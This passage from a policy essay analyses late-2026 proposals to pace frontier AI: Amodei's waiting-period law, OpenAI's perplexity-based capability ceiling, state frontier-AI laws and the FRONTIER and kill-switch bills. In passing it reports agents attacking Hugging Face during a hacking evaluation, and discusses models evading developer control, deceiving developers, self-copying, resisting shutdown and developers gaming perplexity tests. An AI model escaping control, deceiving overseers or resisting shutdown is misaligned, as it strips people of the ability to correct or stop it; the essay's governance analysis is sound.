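Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company can remove sensitive information, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Agreements between developers to slow down may break US antitrust law, so they would need an exemption.

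For the international step, Amodei suggested four increasingly ambitious levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thought was only just possible. He compared it to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

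Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI development, and he too promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) quotes both men. Neither accepted the whole plan.

### The five principles

By 30 November, Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US federal law with five principles:

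1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed independent body would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator could block a release.
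3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily would become compulsory.
4. **Speed limits.** A new frontier model could not help to build more capable successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** In the September essay, this means that developers take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it.

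*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the federal law would be a minimum and that states could go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Zvi strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These points count against the suspicion that Anthropic only wants a weak federal law to protect it from stricter state laws and lawsuits.

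### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. Anthropic's own 14-day trial covers only models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work.

A waiting period limits how many times a year the loop can repeat. Suppose that AI could do all the research for a new model instantly. A 90-day wait would still allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait 26. If each generation doubled the speed of research, four generations would multiply it by 16 and 26 would multiply it by 67 million. Shortages of computing power would limit the growth long before that, but the 14-day rule by itself would hardly restrain an intelligence explosion. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day wait, and that even a short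 delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

Limiting how often developers can start a new generation of models would leave the size of each improvement unlimited. A developer that could start only four generations a year would have a reason to make each improvement as large as possible, and larger jumps are harder to prepare for. The previous model could also keep working during the wait. If a developer updated a single model every week, lawmakers would have to decide which update made it a new model.

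A waiting period also differs from the conditional rule because it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. The agency's power to extend it is therefore the most important part of the proposal. Without that power, a developer could discover during the 90 days that it doesn't understand its model, and then still use the model to help develop the next one.

### OpenAI's ceiling

In their statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable AI may become as well as how it is developed. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They reason that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", which would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. They thereby accept Yampolskiy's distinction between being well looked after and having the final say. The limits could rise as safety techniques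 improved and people became more capable.

A developer would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Every developer would follow the same standards, so that the careful ones didn't fall behind. The main question at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose this because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. It seems a sensible place to start, since much of the other evidence about a model's safety depends on monitorability.

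In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested limiting how much frontier capability grew each year. A ceiling on capability is a stronger limit, because a developer could obey an annual limit and still, over enough years, build something that nobody could control. But the new statement doesn't specify how high the ceiling should be or who could set it, beyond saying that society must decide.

### Perplexity

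To compare models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose it gives the three correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. In general, for n words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

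Here the product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower scores are better. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 0.5 would score 2, and one that gave each a probability of 1 would score 1. Real models predict tokens, which may be parts of words.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models on OpenAI's own computer code. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert to perplexity as follows.

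| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that appeared, or that Pachocki expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki argues that ordinary tests soon become too easy, whereas perplexity has remained a useful measure for years. He fears that AI could start making many discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. Developers would then need a measure that works even when nobody knows which abilities to test for. He wants them to agree on a first capability limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

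He also lists four weaknesses:

- Developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning.
- Some text is unpredictable, so there is a minimum score, and nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, a small improvement could mean a large gain in intelligence.

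### Could perplexity be a legal threshold?

A law limiting capability would first need a score that is comparable across developers. Log-perplexity, a model's total prediction error divided by the number of tokens, depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total error of 800, but one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,100. Their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.73. A law forbidding scores below 0.75 would allow the first model and forbid the second, even though they predict the file equally well.

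According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's data and method of splitting text into tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing the error by the file size instead of the number of tokens, which would make it easier to compare models that split text differently. A regulator could test every developer's models on its own secret collection of texts.

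Abilities that perplexity doesn't measure are harder to deal with. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. If lawmakers in 2023 had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it could have allowed nearly three years of progress in reasoning without any new safeguards.

Developers could also get around the limit by making their models score badly on the test. If the test used computer code, for example, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. A regulator could make this more expensive by using texts from many fields.

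OpenAI's first principle also fails because perplexity can't be used to measure how smart a model is relative to people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models already beat people at predicting the next token, so by that measure AI passed humans before ChatGPT existed. A ceiling relative to people would need tests of what people and models can actually do.

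Perplexity could still be useful as a trigger. Developers can measure it during training, and unlike training compute, it reflects better algorithms as well as more hardware. A law could require close examination of any model below a certain score, and of other models because of their training compute or performance on particular tasks. Perplexity would be a poor basis for permission to proceed, because no one can tell from a score of 0.70 which safeguard a model needs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

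### Who decides, who checks, and what follows a breach

The companies' proposals followed an open letter from their employees. "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier developers when Zvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier for people with different views of the risk to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter.

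On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

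| | Who decides | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Left open | Left open | There is no rule to break yet |
| White House accord | Each company | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's own measures | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators from METR | Bad publicity |
| Amodei's proposed law | Congress, with an agency that can extend waits | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | A regulator can block a dangerous model's release, and courts can award damages for harm |
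| OpenAI's proposal | Developers through common standards, and society as a whole for the ceiling | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the proposed law would give someone outside the company the power to stop it. The voluntary arrangements could still be useful preparation. For example, evaluators who already work inside a company would know where to look if Congress required a waiting period.

### Are the plans too weak?

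Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the November delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. They also can't check the 14-day rule, under which Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other work even in good faith, because some alignment work also makes models more useful.

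Verification between countries would be harder still. The New Indian Express observes that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty excluded underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Verifying a limit on the rate of self-improvement would therefore depend on people inside the facilities where the systems are developed.

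This makes the embedded evaluators more important than they may seem. Zvi welcomes them but reports that developers have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will restrain a company that wants only to satisfy the wording of a law. In *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun worry about relying so heavily on one evaluator, METR, and Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is.

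Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, and UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. He calls Anthropic's actions first steps. They at least address Infobae's criticism of the September essay, that Anthropic had agreed to outside monitoring but not to slowing down unilaterally. A law with real penalties would address more of the critics' objections, but it would still need inspectors who understood what they were inspecting.

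### Would they protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the leading developers would write the rules and then use them to keep others out. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument of this kind, that industries tend to capture the bodies that regulate them. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

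OpenAI replies that it wants an ecosystem in which many companies can succeed, not a race with one winner, but the design of the rules matters more than this assurance. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so if other companies followed the same rule, it would burden the leader and let its rivals catch up. Audits and tests favor large companies, because a company with a thousand engineers can afford them more easily than a newcomer can. The antitrust exemption seems the greatest danger to competition, because companies that may lawfully meet to agree on slower progress could also agree on other things.

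In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose two tests: rules should not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to wider use of existing AI. This would avoid some of the drawbacks of a general slowdown. They remain unsure whether pacing development would do more good than harm.

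### Would they hand the lead to rivals?

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay that Anthropic never made up would therefore erase roughly 12% to 23% of its lead over Chinese developers, and could erase its whole lead over an American rival. Google released its Gemini 4 models while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

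OpenAI complains of having to make safety decisions without knowing what other companies are doing. A federal law would remove most of this problem between American companies, which is the best reason for them to want one.

An American slowdown would not bind China. Amodei proposes maintaining the American lead through controls on chips, stronger protection against theft and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. He thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The New Indian Express criticises this position using a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four scenarios, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the other side races to catch up. That scenario ends because the weaker side grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not because it runs short of chips.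 If that is right, giving Beijing evidence about accidents might do more for a slowdown than export controls would.

The reactions in both countries were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The complaint has some basis, since the plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips.

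### The companies' commercial interest

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest offering in history. A warning that a company's product might soon build its own successors also advertises the product. Reuters reported that the shares rose by about 10% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the essay.

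Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, which listed a postponement of more than a month among the risks to the business. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. According to Zvi, it adds that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

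OpenAI has an interest too, since common limits would spare it the disadvantage of pausing while its rivals carried on. These interests don't make the companies' warnings false, and some of their proposals, such as liability for harm, would cost them money. But the interests are a good reason not to take the companies' word about their own restraint. Anthropic says that it will extend the delay in January if its safety and security work isn't ready. It could let METR confirm and publish the planned and actual start dates, which would take little effort and let outsiders check at least that part of the claim.

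## What current AI laws regulate and what they leave out

Most AI laws deal with what existing systems do to particular people. They cover discrimination in hiring and lending, the use of personal data, fake sexual images and products that mislead customers. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes most US state AI laws and proposals as being about bias, discrimination or consumer deception. No AI law, however, requires Anthropic to publish the dates of a delayed training run.

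A case about hiring software shows how such a rule works. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that in 2020 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The commission sued under a 1967 law against age discrimination, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to the more than 200 people it had turned away, an average of less than $2,000 each.

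The commission could point to a specific use of the software and to people it had harmed, and the company could compensate them afterwards. The law didn't need to mention AI because it applies to employers' decisions however they make them. Rules on deepfakes also depend on a victim coming forward. Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, a person who finds a fake sexual image of herself on a website can require the site to remove it within 48 hours.

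An AI model that is designing its successor in a data centre may not have harmed anyone yet, and if it later escapes control, there may be no court left to hold anyone liable. A few recent laws try to address such models before they cause harm.

### Four laws for frontier models

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. GPT-4 would qualify, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

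In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Developers can sign it to show that they comply. Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in another way. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-improvement and power-seeking among the possible causes.

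California was the first American state to pass a law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's proposed requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely.

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

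- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California law recognises loss of control only as a sudden event with many casualties or very costly damage. The gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe would fall outside the definition because it involves no single incident.

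California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Each company chooses what its framework contains. It can also weaken the framework, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy in February 2026, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

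According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, a 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model they had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits that rule. The final law mostly follows California's, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

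Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the state House had passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to none. The audits only partly address the complaint about enforcement in California. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include following the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

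| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
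| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework, summarise risks from internal use, report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but report within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and the new office | State attorney general and the emergency management agency |
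| Maximum main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

EU penalties can be far larger than state ones. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face an EU fine of €1.5 billion, while the highest state penalty for a single violation is $3 million, about 0.004% of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. A company might still obey state law to protect its reputation, or because a false statement about risk could also get it into trouble with its investors.

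The state laws currently cover very few models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But as algorithms improve, developers will be able to build equally capable models with too little computing to come under these laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year, but only the legislature can change them.

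It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents didn't kill or injure anyone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's evaluation tested hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exception applies.

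### One model under all four laws

Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year from AI products, has offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, and sells some of its products in Europe. On 5 January 2027 it finishes training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that can design its own successor. Staff in all three offices use the model for research, but the company never sells it.

In the EU, the company would probably have no duties for this model. The Act applies to models that a developer puts on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that designs the company's next product is essential to that product. The company could answer that it is selling the successor, not the model that designed it. If the regulator lost, the Commission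 might hear nothing until the company prepared to sell the successor in Europe. The Commission could then restrict the successor's sale or have it withdrawn, but it couldn't stop the work in San Francisco.

The American state laws handle this case better because their definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a model and using it internally. In California and New York, the company's framework would have to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Illinois would not require a framework until 2028. All three states would require the company to send officials a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

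If the company sent its last summary on 31 December, it might not send another for three months, until the end of March. If the model did its research instantly and the company observed Anthropic's 14-day wait between generations, the company could start six new generations before officials read about the first. In California, the company could also propose a different, reasonable schedule, while New York's office would have to agree to any change.

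The summary might not reveal much either. The laws don't list the ability to design a successor as a catastrophic risk, so the company would have to decide whether this ability made it materially more likely that a model would evade control and cause enough harm to count as catastrophic. An honest company would probably tell the officials, but one that had persuaded itself the risk was small could lawfully say very little. An employee who worked on these risks could warn the authorities sooner. The laws in California and Illinois protect such employees from retaliation, but the RAISE Act does not.

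None of the three state laws lets an official order a developer to stop. New York and Illinois come closest, because they bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is more like registering a business than applying for a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. An attorney general might ask a court to stop the company under some other law, but would have to persuade a judge that a system nobody outside the company had seen was dangerous enough to justify it.

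Even a laboratory that had raised $10 billion from investors wouldn't be a large developer in any of the three states if it had no revenue. It wouldn't have to publish a framework, summarise its internal risks or file a disclosure statement. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the main penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers. The revenue test is a sensible way to protect small companies under most kinds of AI law, but it works badly for a danger that a company can create without having any customers.

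### How near-term regulation differs from long-term governance

Near-term regulation sets requirements for current AI systems and the people who develop and use them. Long-term governance means the institutions and rules that would determine whether, when and how people build AI systems more capable than humans.

| | Near-term regulation | Long-term governance |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What existing systems do, such as screening job applicants | Whether, when and how to build systems beyond human ability |
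| Timing | Often after a complaint, or around the time of a release | Before anyone builds the system |
| Evidence available | Complaints, company records and tests of the system itself | Forecasts, theoretical arguments and experiments on weaker systems |
| Reversibility | People can usually correct a bad system or a bad rule | A loss of control might be permanent |
| Jurisdiction | A state, a country or the EU | Every country able to build the system |
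| Remedy | Compensation, fines, withdrawal from sale | Prevention, through inspection, limits or a ban |

Many laws don't fit neatly into one category. Since 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The city doesn't wait for complaints because applicants rejected by software rarely find out why. The iTutorGroup applicant found out only after trying a different date of birth. Evidence about ordinary harms can be scarce too, and regulators have already found ways to look for it in advance.

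Ordinary harms aren't always reversible either. A fake sexual image can keep circulating long after the first website removes it, and $2,000 doesn't restore a lost career. But even after the worst hiring scandal, courts can still hear the case and a legislature can still change the law, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI could remove both institutions. Some long-term governance measures are also easy to reverse. For example, Congress could repeal a 90-day waiting period if it turned out to be useless.

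State borders limit the three state laws less than they seem to, at least for products. Crowell & Moring point out that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice includes every major developer in the world. A state has much less power over an out-of-state company whose model has no users. If the hypothetical company did all its work on the model in Texas, New York's law wouldn't apply to that model, because the law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

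The four frontier laws matter for both near-term regulation and long-term governance. They place duties on companies that exist today, and they require evidence, such as incident reports and risk assessments, that a future regulator would need to decide whether development should continue. But they don't make anyone responsible for that decision.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. President Trump's June executive order set up voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026), and the White House accord of September is also voluntary.

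The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI can't be controlled but still called the bill a "positive step" (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a structure like that of the state laws, with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, and duties that increase with the developer's size. Large developers would publish frameworks and have yearly audits, as in Illinois, but the frameworks would have to meet minimum federal requirements. The definition of an incident is broader and would include any loss of control of a frontier model, even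 if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would have been much easier to classify.

The main addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

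This power would cover the hypothetical company, and even the laboratory with no revenue, because it applies to every frontier developer. Using it would be harder, because the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". If officials believed that the model might produce an uncontrollable successor in six months, the company could reply that six months isn't imminent and that the current model had passed its tests. If officials waited for better evidence while research sped up, as Christiano expects, the evidence might come too late to use.

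The officials would also need to know that the model existed. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from internal use. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to their records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. This arrangement is a better source of information than a quarterly summary written by the company. But a laboratory with no revenue would escape these duties too, since even the "large" category requires revenue of more than $50 million over three years.

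Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026), the verifiers would treat a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is reasonable for a risk of $1 billion in damage, but it is a strange one for superintelligence, where it could permit almost anything because the promised benefits are so large.

The bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Being able to raise it would help companies as large training runs became routine. Being unable to lower it would leave out a dangerous model that needed less computing because of better algorithms, even though the bill requires officials to take such advances into account.

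### Recursive self-improvement and shutdown

The July bill has no rule specifically about AI that builds better AI. In November Trahan was rewriting it to add one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement and expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

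If that report is right, the hypothetical company would have to tell the government what its model was doing, which none of the four existing laws clearly requires. That would be a large improvement, but disclosure doesn't slow anything down, so the rule would be much weaker than the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law. The disclosure rule's value would depend on whether officials used what they learned to issue an emergency order.

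Other members of Congress want stricter rules. Besides the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions the Human Control Over AI Act. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce this bill, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until the government had put specified safeguards in place. It would also make it a crime for employees to disable technical safeguards. A framework by Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to report unsafe recursive self-improvement promptly. An earlier bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

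The AI Kill Switch Act would revive an idea Newsom vetoed in California. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users' access (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

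A working off switch is worth requiring and would cost little compared with most proposals for controlling AI. But under the bill, the switch would be used after an incident, and by then the system might have copied itself to computers that the developer doesn't own. A legal requirement also can't ensure that the system won't resist being switched off, which is the unsolved problem of corrigibility, or that anyone will know when to press the switch, which was Wiener's worry.

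The two bills might also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue in court that only the Commerce Secretary had the authority to issue it.

### Who may override state law

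Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Technology companies have wanted Congress to do this for AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

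Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, contends that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

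The pressure has had some effect anyway. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems, and the state replaced it with a law based on notices before any court had ruled on the lawsuits. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill much like California's was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, then won a seat in that Senate and plans to try again.

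Obernolte and Trahan have proposed to restrict state AI laws less with each draft. In June they proposed a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies build AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The bill they introduced in July would bar new state obligations on developers only for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and Trahan's summary lists all three measures as targets. Her November outline would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal law does, but she had not released the full text by the end of that month.

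At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued that different rules in every state are especially expensive for small businesses. Based on its own assumptions, his group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The complaint about small businesses may well be fair for laws on hiring or chatbots, but it is a poor argument against the frontier laws, which apply to a handful of developers and define a frontier model in almost the same words.

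Butler answered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division seems right for loss of control, because a state can learn a good deal about a developer within its borders but can do little about a model in the next state and nothing about one in China.

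If Congress overrode the state laws and the federal replacement was weak or arrived late, developers would have fewer duties than they have now. Letting stronger state laws remain in force would prevent that, though courts would have to decide what "stronger" means. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law required audits but set no 72-hour deadline.

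### The incoming Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to look into serious AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

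The pending bills, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, will lapse in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four from Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. WLRN reports that in September Trump called the idea that AI would take over a "hoax" and said the regulation that AI developers were asking for could bankrupt them.

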